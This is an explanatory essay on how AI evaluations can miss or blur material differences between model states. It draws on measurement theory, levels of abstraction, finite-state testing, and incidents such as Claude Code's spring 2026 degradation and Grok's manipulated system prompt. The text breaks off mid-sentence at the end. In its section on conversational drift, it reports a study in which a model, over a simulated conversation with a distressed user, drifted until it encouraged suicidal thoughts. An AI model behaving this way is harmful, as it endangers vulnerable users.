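# Can benchmarks tell materially different AI model states apart?

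## What an evaluation measures and what a model state is

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system under fixed rules. In the most common form, an evaluator gives a language model a set of questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers as the score. A question with its marking rule is an item, a set of items is an evaluation suite, and a suite published for general use is a benchmark. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new version is ready for release, companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

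Nearly all of these uses involve comparing systems, such as the current version with last month's or one vendor's model with another's. The evaluation helps only if its result changes when the systems differ in a way that matters to the decision, which does not always happen. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's own evaluations did not capture the degradation that users were reporting.

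### How a language model produces an output

A language model continues text. It works in tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The model itself consists of weights, millions or billions of numbers that took their values during training. Given the text so far, the computer runs it through the weights and arrives at one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

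$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The formula gives "cat" a probability of about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.50 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling reduces to choosing the most probable token.

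A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single answer is only one sample of what it might write. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.66 and another that gives it 0.95 will usually both write "cat". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because providers process requests in batches, which affects the arithmetic.

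### Weights, configuration and conversation

A model state is a particular condition of an AI system. The term can refer to the weights, the configuration around them, or the condition of one running conversation.

Developers change the weights mainly by fine-tuning and quantization. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a model that only completes text into an assistant that follows instructions, and they can also use it to adapt the assistant to a specialist field. It may alter every weight, or it may leave the original weights unchanged and train small add-on matrices that an operator can swap in and out. Quantization stores the weights, or the intermediate values of the computation, with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32 or 16. The model then fits on cheaper hardware, with what Barolo calls a slight loss of accuracy.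 Fine-tuning can fail to change a model's behaviour as intended, and quantization can change behaviour that developers hoped to preserve.

The configuration is everything around the weights that affects behaviour. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), the tools the model can call, the reasoning effort (how much working-out it generates before it answers), any stored memory, and the serving software and hardware. Anthropic serves the same Claude models on three makes of chip. One of the 2025 faults was in the code that picks the next token, which sometimes excluded the most probable token even though the weights were fine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to note which provider they used, since different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

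A model's state also depends on the conversation, although its weights do not change while a user chats. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless", so the application continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with the new one. The model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. A model forty messages into a job is therefore in a different state from the same model at the first message, and a benchmark of single questions tests the model only at the first message.

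In a case from spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which involved configuration and conversation but not the model's weights.

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because its tests showed slightly lower intelligence for much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade and the company reversed it on April 7.
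- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. A broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, included one that showed a 3% drop.

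Someone who identified the system by its model name alone would have recorded no change at all between February and April.

### The evaluation chain

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes an evaluation as three nested operations: selecting the items, scoring the model on each, and aggregating the results. If we also count choosing the system at the start, recording its outputs before scoring, and comparing results at the end, there are six steps. A difference between two model states can be lost at any of them.

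1. *Choose a system.* If the evaluator writes down only the model's name, two different configurations of it pass as one system.
2. *Choose inputs.* A difference that appears only on questions outside the suite leaves no trace in the results.
3. *Record outputs.* The evaluator usually keeps one answer per item, which leaves out the probabilities behind the answer and the computation that led to it.
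4. *Score each output.* A marking rule that allows only "correct" and "incorrect" gives the same zero to a medicine dose that is 5% too high and to one that is ten times too high.
5. *Average.* Extra errors on some items vanish from the score if extra successes on others match them.
6. *Compare.* The evaluator asks whether the gap between two scores is bigger than chance would produce, and a real gap that is too small then counts as no gap.

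Losses at the first three steps are permanent unless the evaluator runs the test again, because the missing information was never collected. After losses at the scoring and averaging steps, an evaluator can still mark or average in another way if the full list of outputs or item results from before the averaging still exists. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run generates such a record and that evaluators routinely discard it once they have the score. To show that publishing these records is practical, the paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise calls summary figures such as mean accuracy insufficient on their own, and asks evaluators to keep full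 logs together with the model version, the provider and all relevant settings.

### Two assistants with the same score

In an invented example, a test suite has 100 questions: 20 on medicine doses, 20 on trivia and 60 on everyday matters. Assistant A gets all 20 dose questions wrong and the rest right, while Assistant B gets all 20 trivia questions wrong and the rest right. Both score 80, but on 40 of the questions one assistant is right and the other is wrong.

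An equivalence class is a group of states that a given test or description cannot tell apart. If an evaluator looks only at the score, A and B belong to the same class, along with any other assistant that gets exactly 80 questions right, which can happen in about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ ways. If the evaluator looks at the item results, A and B belong to different classes. The same two assistants are classified differently because the level of description, meaning the set of properties the evaluator chose to observe, has changed.

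Granularity is how fine the differences are that an evaluation can detect. A closely related term in measurement is resolution. JCGM's *4.14 resolution*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines it as the smallest change in the measured quantity that perceptibly changes the reading. The score in the example moves in steps of one question. JCGM's *4.16 discrimination threshold*, in the same vocabulary, defines that threshold as the largest change that leaves the reading where it was. By analogy, the threshold here is at least forty items, because a developer could turn A into B, altering the result on forty items, and the score would stay at 80. The entry adds that the threshold can depend on how the change is applied. In the example, one new error with nothing to offset it changes the score, but twenty new errors offset by twenty new successes do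 not.

A difference between model states is material if it would change the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. The difference between A and B is material for a hospital that wants an assistant for its nurses, because A is dangerous. It is also material for a publisher of quiz books, but for the publisher A is the better choice. It is not material for a company that needs help only with the sixty everyday matters, since either would do.

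Evaluators can get granularity wrong in two ways. Merging is treating materially different states as one, as the hospital would if it bought the cheaper product because both scored 80. Splitting is treating immaterially different states as two. Suppose the hospital buys B, and a technician uses software to compare its answers letter by letter with last week's. The software raises an alarm because B wrote "0.5 g" where it had written "500 mg", which is the same dose. Random sampling alone will often trigger such alarms.

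Real models behave roughly like this, though less neatly. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the item-level results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning tasks. Two versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a gap of seven answers in 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on logical puzzles with three objects, so their overall scores wouldn't help someone choose between them for either task.

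It is harder to judge whether another of their pairs differs materially. Two variants of the smaller Mistral 7B model correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions asking for the funniest misspelling of a name. One was about 30 percentage points ahead where the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead where it was C. The variants seem to differ more in which option letters they favour than in how well they judge humour. These gaps are large, but a user who never gives the model multiple-choice questions might reasonably consider them immaterial.

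Luo and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) provides figures on this from pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points. The median gap between these models was 1.24 points overall, 4.70 within subject categories and 5.02 within skill categories. Some of the extra difference within categories must be noise, because each category has fewer questions than the whole suite and the calculation averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction. Even two runs of one model would show a gap above zero. It is unclear how much of the 5 points would remain after correcting for this.

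### Which details an evaluation may discard

Scores are summaries, so they are meant to lose information, and this alone doesn't make them bad. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data". A few quantities replace more figures than anyone could take in, and they should keep as much of the relevant information as possible. He also saw that relevance depends on the question. Given the same table of smallpox patients, some statisticians treated the proportion of vaccinated people as relevant to their inquiry and others dismissed it.

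An evaluator can replace a record of answers with a score, without losing information about the quantity being estimated, if the score is sufficient in Fisher's sense. A statistic is sufficient for a quantity if nothing else calculated from the same sample adds information about that quantity. Suppose an assistant has the same chance $p$ of getting each of 100 questions right, independently of the others. Then every record with 80 right answers has the same probability, $p^{80}(1-p)^{20}$, whichever 80 they are. Knowing which questions the assistant failed would add nothing to an estimate of $p$, so the evaluator could discard the record and keep only the score.

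That supposition is false for assistant A. Its chance of success is close to zero on doses and close to one on everything else, so 80% is not its chance of success on either. The hospital needs a separate score for doses, but it does not need all hundred item results, at least if all wrong doses are equally bad.

This is why official guidance starts with the purpose of the test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, outlines draft practices released for comment in January 2026, which begin with defining objectives before any test is run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that the purpose also affects how scores should be summarized. Mean accuracy suits a question about typical performance, but an evaluator assessing risk may want the worst case.

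## How the level of description decides which systems count as the same

The hospital and the quiz publisher compared the same two assistants but needed to observe different things about them. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such choices precisely. He defines an observable as a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. A level of abstraction, his term for a level of description, is a finite set of one or more observables. Two systems are the same at that level if they have the same value for every observable in the set.

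One of his examples is a traffic light. In Rome, a single observable with the values red, amber and green may be enough. In Oxford it needs a fourth value, because British lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle. An engineer who builds the lights would record wavelength instead. The driver's "red" covers a band of wavelengths, so two lamps of slightly different reds are the same for the driver but different for the engineer.

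An orderly system can look random when it is described with too few observables. Floridi imagines someone watching chess from an angle that shows only the files, the columns running from one player to the other. A rook moving along its file seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen by chance. With a second view that shows the rows, the observer can reconstruct the whole game.

### Marr's levels and the temperature of a gas

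The neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known levels of description for information-processing systems in 1982. His computational level describes what a system does, such as sorting a list of names. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, such as merge sort or bubble sort. The implementation level describes how that procedure is physically carried out, for instance by Python code running on a laptop or by a person sorting index cards.

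Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat these levels as successive coarse-grainings. To coarse-grain a system is to group together all the detailed states that agree on some property of interest. If $S$ stands for the set of possible states at each level, two maps connect the three sets:

$$S_{\text{impl}} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} S_{\text{alg}} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} S_{\text{comp}}$$

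The map $g$ takes each physical state to the algorithm it runs, and $h$ takes each algorithm to the input-output mapping it computes. Both maps are many-to-one, and the items that a map takes to the same result form an equivalence class. For example, $g$ groups the laptop with the person with the cards if both are running merge sort, and $h$ groups merge sort with bubble sort because both sort the list.

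Two systems that differ at the computational level must also differ at the two finer levels, but two systems that agree at the computational level may or may not differ at the finer levels. An evaluator can therefore treat a real difference in behaviour as proof that something in the system is different, but can't treat identical behaviour as proof that the systems are the same at every level.

Physicists describe gases in the same way. The exact state of a gas, its microstate, specifies the position and velocity of every molecule, and an enormous number of microstates share the same temperature and pressure. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) states the general rule. A physicist chooses some large-scale quantities $M_1, \dots, M_K$, and two microstates $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as the same if and only if $M_j(x_1) = M_j(x_2)$ for every $j$. A physicist who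 chooses other quantities, or rounds them more coarsely, will group the microstates differently.

The comparison with gases fails in one important way. For a large system with a given energy, a single group usually contains more than 99.99% of the possible microstates, measured by volume. Nearly all of the gas's possible states therefore look alike, and it rarely matters which one it is in. Test scores don't guarantee this kind of similarity, since assistants A and B both scored 80 but only one of them is safe to ask about medicine.

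### A ladder of levels for AI systems

Six levels cover most of what engineers, evaluators and users look at.

| Level | What one observes | A difference it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Every stored number | A new system prompt |
| Input-output function | The logits for every possible text | The order of the hidden units |
| Output distribution as served | The probability of each reply, under a given configuration | Whether training or a prompt produced the behaviour |
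| Record on a suite | The outputs or results for a fixed set of items | Behaviour on all other questions |
| Score | One number | Which items the model failed |
| Product as used | What users get from real tasks and whole sessions | Internal changes that don't affect their work |

A network with its hidden units reordered has different weights and the same function. Hidden units are the intermediate steps of a neural network: each one adds up its inputs with certain weights, applies a simple function $\sigma$ to the sum, and passes the result on. With one layer of them, the network computes

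$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b)$$

where $W_1$ and $b$ hold the numbers going into the hidden units and $W_2$ holds the weights coming out. Suppose an engineer shuffles the units with a permutation matrix $P$ and moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. Then

$$W_2 P^{\top}\sigma(P W_1 x + P b) = W_2 P^{\top} P\,\sigma(W_1 x + b) = f(x).$$

The first step holds because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so shuffling before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because $P^{\top}P$ undoes the shuffle. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Software that compares the weight files would detect a reordering, but in exact arithmetic no input to the network could reveal it. On real hardware, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Reordering also leaves the network's mechanism intact, but other networks compute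 the same function by different mechanisms.

Two models that compute different functions can also provide identical services. In the earlier three-word example, the logits for "cat", "ball" and "car" were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Suppose a second model always produces exactly double the logits of the first, so 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 here. If the operator serves the first model at a temperature of 1 and the second at 2, dividing by the temperature cancels the doubling. Both services then write "cat" with a probability of 0.66, and their probabilities match on every other prompt too.

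The reverse happens when an operator runs one set of weights under two system prompts, one asking for cautious medical advice and the other for jokes. The function is also the same in both cases, because it covers every possible text, including texts that begin with either prompt. But the output distributions as served are very different.

Only some levels of the ladder determine the next one up, so the ladder is not a single chain of coarse-grainings like Marr's. Weights determine the function, and a record determines the score. But what a service will write also depends on its configuration, and a record is only a sample of what it might have written. The score and the quality of the product as used do not determine each other, because users ask questions outside the suite and work in long sessions. The users' level therefore consists of other observables, some of them finer than anything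 in the record.

### Where the system ends

A system prompt is an input to the bare model like any other text, so changing it does not make a new system. An evaluator testing the deployed product should count a new prompt as a new system, because the prompt is a component that users do not write, often cannot see, and are affected by in every conversation. The evaluator therefore has to state whether the system being tested includes the prompt.

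Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, apply Floridi's method to audits of whether an AI system's symbols mean anything. Their auditor declares the system's boundary and then records whether each component belongs to the system or to the measuring instrument. Presenting part of the instrument as part of the system fails the audit. The rule is just as useful for ordinary benchmarks. If an evaluator puts five worked examples before each question, those examples are part of the instrument, and a hospital that buys the product will not get them.

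Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, shows how much can change outside the model. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, made early that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. In July the bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update in code upstream of the bot, which had been live for 16 hours and which the company described as independent of the underlying language model. The instructions it identified as harmful included one describing the bot as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Someone testing only the underlying model during those 16 hours would have had no reason to find anything wrong.

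### Claude Code in spring 2026

The three changes to Claude Code described earlier also left the model's weights unchanged, and they did not affect the API, which developers use to access the models directly. So in early April, an evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API would have missed the degradation that some users who selected Opus 4.6 in Claude Code were experiencing.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Where it appeared |
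|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions on the default setting |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions with the new prompt |

The first two changes overlapped for about two weeks, and none of the three was active between April 10 and April 16. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change reached different users on a different schedule. Users were in much the same position as Floridi's chess observer. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product, but users had no such notice of the new system prompt or the lost reasoning, so the quality could seem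 to vary at random.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither staff use of the product nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The clearing bug was especially hard to find because a test that opens a fresh session for each question never reaches the idle state that triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

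The prompt change is the clearest example of merging. Anthropic's first set of evaluations showed no regression, so it put the old and new prompts in one equivalence class. The broader set separated them. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not report how many items that evaluation contained or how much its score normally varies, so it is hard to judge whether the first set contained the wrong questions or too few.

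One user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of change in how Claude worked, which the share of correct answers does not measure. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms she reported fit the three causes.

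InfoQ also reports a complaint that Anthropic had published benchmark results for one system prompt and then changed the prompt users were getting. Others pointed out that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can tell when this happens only from detailed logs. A single model's name therefore describes the product poorly. Anthropic's remedies bring its testing closer to what customers use. More of its staff will use the exact public version, and it will run a broad suite of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt.

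### Drift within a conversation

A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation while its weights and configuration stay fixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues let copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift from the assigned persona within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suggested that the system prompt influences each reply less as the conversation grows because it makes up a smaller share of the context.

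Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured drift in real programming sessions. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual manner. The drift is the control's average rating minus the session's.

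In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model picked Python after the coding session but said it had no preferences after reading the filler. Several models also broke the format or wrote far longer replies when the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction.

The size of the drift is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge, itself a Claude model, measured an average of only 0.165 points, and scores from judges in five model families differed even in direction. Pooling them left an effect of about 1% of the scale. The first figure is also weak because the other companies' models were continuing a transcript that Claude had produced. Still, simple counts of features such as hedging phrases, which need no judge, also showed a shift. This shift was present at the first measurement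 and did not grow over the session, which fits poorly with the idea that a system prompt slowly loses influence. Drift also varies widely between models. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead recorded activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, while three open-weight models played hundreds of characters. The difference between the default assistant's average activation and the characters' average gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could track a conversation. Programming and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end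 until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such responses.

Coding left the persona stable in one study and disturbed it in the other. Different models cannot fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested Qwen 3 32B, which drifted in all 57 sessions of *ContextEcho*. But the studies measured different observables, and Ding and colleagues could not reproduce the behavioural score by steering activations along one axis. The start and end of a coding session may well count as the same state when measured along the axis, but as different states when measured by answers to personal questions.

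Most programmers won't be affected if a model gradually starts saying it likes Python, but a change that breaks its output format is material to anyone whose software has to read the reply.

### Whether some levels are privileged

One could conclude that "the same system" means nothing until someone names a purpose. Floridi (2011), in *The Informational Nature of Personal Identity*, argues for this view with the example of a hospital that has become a school. It is the same building for a visitor who needs directions, but not for someone who wants to know what happens inside. Similarly, Theseus's ship, whose planks have been replaced one by one, is still his ship for the tax office, but a collector of original planks will not pay the same price for it. For Floridi, asking whether it is the same ship without specifying a purpose is like asking a price without naming a currency. He denies that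 this is relativism, because some levels of description serve a given purpose better than others. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, accepts a similar dependence for a proposed measure of intelligence, under which one brain counts as two different computational systems when described by its synapses and by its molecules.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, works out what this means for models that developers keep retraining. Following a tradition that goes back to Locke, he ties sameness to a kind of thing:

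$$x =_{\varphi} y \iff R_{\varphi}(x, y)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the kind and $R_{\varphi}$ is an equivalence relation suited to it. For sets, the relation holds when two sets have the same elements. If the relation for AI systems required the same physical make-up, a retrained system would never count as the same system. Ferrario proposes instead that two systems of a kind are identical if they perform the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk, are subject to the same criteria of trustworthiness, and meet those criteria to compatible degrees.

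Evaluators who use such a criterion need to define "compatible" carefully. Suppose it means "within two percentage points", and three successive versions judge 90%, 88% and 86% of loans correctly. Each version matches the one before it, but the third does not match the first, so matching is not an equivalence relation. In practice, a system could get steadily worse through a series of updates that each count as no change. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing every version with the one originally approved.

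The opposing view is that nature, or the machine, has a say in which groupings are good ones. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, make the case for physics. An ice cube melts whether or not anyone is ignorant of its molecules, so temperature and entropy cannot just reflect what observers happen to know. Observers do choose which variables to start with. But those variables may predict their own future badly, and then the observers have to add others until prediction stops improving. Formally, two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same state if and only if they give every possible future $F$ the same probability:

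$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(F \mid h) = \Pr(F \mid h')$$

Once an observer chooses the initial observables, the system's dynamics determine how finely the grouping must be refined to predict them as well as possible. For each choice, there is exactly one coarsest grouping that does this.

The Claude Code bug fits this argument. Two sessions could have identical visible messages even though one has lost its earlier reasoning. Someone who records only the messages would treat the sessions as one state, but they are likely to continue differently. Anyone who wants to predict the messages has to include the stored reasoning in the description. Successful interventions also support the argument. Lu and colleagues changed what a model did by holding its activations within a range, which is good evidence that their axis is more than a convenient label.

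Consciousness is a harder case for Floridi because an observer's purpose does not seem able to settle whether a system is conscious. If a machine can suffer, its suffering does not depend on what the observer wants to know. Chandaria and colleagues recast the dispute as a search for the critical level, the coarsest description that keeps everything consciousness depends on, though they concede that coarse-graining alone does not single out any particular set of levels. Theorists disagree about whether a simulated mind is like a simulated calculator, which really calculates, or a simulated hurricane, which makes nothing wet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses an argument by Lerchner to set a limit on Floridi's method: levels of abstraction are valid tools, but choosing one does not determine what a system is.

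For evaluations, the two positions are closer than they seem. Shalizi and Moore let the observer choose the first observables, and Floridi accepts that some levels serve a goal better than others. A hospital's purpose determines that doses matter and trivia doesn't, but not whether last month's dose score predicts next month's. If the provider edits the system prompt in between and the errors change with it, the hospital must also track the prompt, even though its staff have no other interest in what the prompt contains.

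## Why any fixed set of tests groups different models together

An evaluation suite describes a model only by its results on the suite's items. A suite has a few hundred or a few thousand items, but the possible inputs are practically endless, so some models that behave differently on other inputs will always get the same results. The conclusions an evaluator can draw from a good result depend on which other models could have produced it.

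### Equivalence under a suite

Let $T$ be a suite of $n$ items and $R_T(M)$ the record that a model $M$ produces on it. Two models are equivalent under the suite if they produce the same record:

$$M \sim_T M' \iff R_T(M) = R_T(M')$$

Having the same test record is an equivalence relation, unlike scoring within two percentage points of each other. If each update in a series matches the one before, they all have the same record, so their test results cannot drift.

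If a model samples its answers, its record can change from run to run, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Two such models are equivalent under the suite if every possible record has the same probability for both. By this standard, the two earlier models that write "cat" with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.95 are different. Repeating the suite enough times will reveal that difference, but it can't reveal differences on inputs the suite leaves out.

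If each of $n$ questions is marked right or wrong, there are $2^n$ possible records but only $n+1$ possible total scores. For 100 questions, that makes about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ records and 101 scores.

Suppose that only 20 questions exist, and that a model is just a list of the ones it gets right. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, such models. A suite of five questions sorts them into 32 records of right and wrong answers, with 32,768 models sharing each record. The models with a perfect record include one that would fail all fifteen remaining questions. Scores group even more models together. Ten different records have three right answers out of five, so 327,680 models share that score. Real models have far more than 20 possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

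If the evaluator adds a sixth question, each group of 32,768 models splits into two groups of 16,384. Models that were in different groups stay separate, because their results on the first five questions still differ. In general, adding items can split groups but never merge them, provided each item runs in a fresh session and the evaluator keeps the full record. The same holds for models that sample their answers, because the probabilities of the longer records determine those of the shorter ones.

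Adding questions to a benchmark can give two models the same total score even if their scores differed before. Suppose one model gets a question right and another gets it wrong, so their scores on a one-question benchmark are 1 and 0. If the evaluator adds a question that only the second model gets right, both models score 1 out of 2.

### Moore's experiments on black boxes

Edward F. Moore (not the Moore who wrote with Shalizi) studied this problem decades before language models, in a 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, with sequential machines. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states. When it receives an input symbol, it produces an output and moves to a next state, and both depend only on the current state and the input. The experimenter chooses the inputs and observes the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

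Moore showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. If the longest run in the experiment has 1,000 inputs, the different machine could be a copy of the original with a counter that changes the outputs from the 1,001st input onwards. The counter needs extra states, but the experimenter can't see them. Extending the run to 2,000 inputs doesn't solve the problem, because another machine could change its outputs from the 2,001st.

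This argument depends on fixing the experiment before choosing which machines to compare. For any two particular machines that behave differently, some finite input sequence will separate them, but no finite experiment can separate one machine from all others.

"Different" here means different in behaviour. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, define two states as equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Merging equivalent states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique apart from the names of its states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem applies a similar idea to histories, where two histories are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same result for both. For a machine that reports whether it has received an even number of 1s, the histories "11" and "0110" are equivalent, while "1" is not equivalent to either. There are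 two classes of histories, so the smallest such machine has two states. Shalizi and Moore's rule for grouping histories uses the same idea with probabilities.

Bisimulation is a stricter comparison for systems that make choices. Every step that either system can take must have a matching step in the other, and the two resulting states must match in the same way. For example, suppose that after taking a coin, one drinks machine lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another picks at random which of the two buttons will work. Both machines allow the same sequences of events, but they are not equivalent under bisimulation because the customer's options after the coin are different. For machines without such choices, bisimulation amounts to having the same outputs for every input sequence.

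All these definitions refer to every possible continuation. Equivalence under a suite replaces "every" with the ones on a list.

### Complete tests and what they cost

Moore's argument works because the hidden machine may have any number of states. Lee and Yannakakis explain that testers therefore have to assume a limit on that number, or the test might never reach the faulty part. Testers also have to assume that the machine does not change during the experiment, which users of Claude Code could not rely on in spring 2026.

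A finite test can prove that two machines are completely equivalent if their number of states is limited. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to construct such a test. Suppose the tester has a full description of one machine with $n$ states and knows that the other has at most $m$ states, where $m \geq n$. The method has three steps.

1. Find input sequences that lead the known machine to each of its states and through each of its transitions.
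2. After each of these sequences, try every possible string of up to $m-n$ further inputs.
3. After each string, apply a set of inputs that produces different outputs from any two different states of the known machine, to check where the machine has ended up.

If the two machines give the same outputs on all the resulting sequences, they will give the same outputs on every input sequence of any length.

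Checking which state the machine ends up in matters because a machine can give the right output but move to the wrong state, so that only later outputs are wrong. Chow gives examples of such faults that a tester would miss by trying every transition once and checking only its output. The Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning was similar.

Chow worked through three real designs with pencil and paper.

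| Design | States | Inputs | Test sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics command language | 7 | 18 | About 400 | Eight errors |
| Process control module | 5 | 4 | 48 | One subtle error in the order of operations |
| Telephone switching module, simplified | 11 | 5 | 135 | No errors so far, with most sequences still unchecked |

In all three cases, Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design, so $m = n$. Under that assumption, a complete test is moderately long. Lee and Yannakakis give its length as proportional to $pn^3$, where $p$ is the number of input symbols, if the tester can reliably reset the machine. But each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly $p$, because there are $p^{m-n}$ strings of $m-n$ inputs. For the graphics language, allowing one extra state would raise the number of sequences from 400 to about 7,200, and allowing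 three would raise it to about 2.3 million.

Peleska (2008) notes that hardware limits make every real system finite-state in principle, but that the limit on the number of states is far too large for equivalence testing to be practical. A language model running on a real computer also has finitely many states, but too many for an evaluator ever to work through.

Testers can reduce the work by simplifying the description. The telephone module originally had 17 states, 13 inputs and three control variables, and Chow reduced it to 11 states and five inputs before generating any tests. This method includes dropping less important inputs, and Chow also recommends combining related physical inputs into one abstract input. The proof of equivalence then covers only the simplified machine. If two combined inputs should produce different responses but don't, tests of the simplified design may miss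 the fault.

Testing also takes less work when the tester can read the machine's current state directly, as some communication protocols allow. If that reading is reliable and faults add no states, the tester can build a complete test by going through every transition and checking the state at each step.

### A fault behind one input sequence

A simple example shows why no cleverer method can avoid the exponential amount of testing. One machine always outputs 0. A second machine works like a combination lock, outputting 1 if the first $L$ inputs after a reset exactly match a secret sequence and 0 otherwise.

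If there are $k$ input symbols, there are $k^L$ possible combinations. A tester who resets the machine and enters $L$ random symbols has one chance in $k^L$ of finding the difference. After $q$ independent attempts, the probability of having found it is

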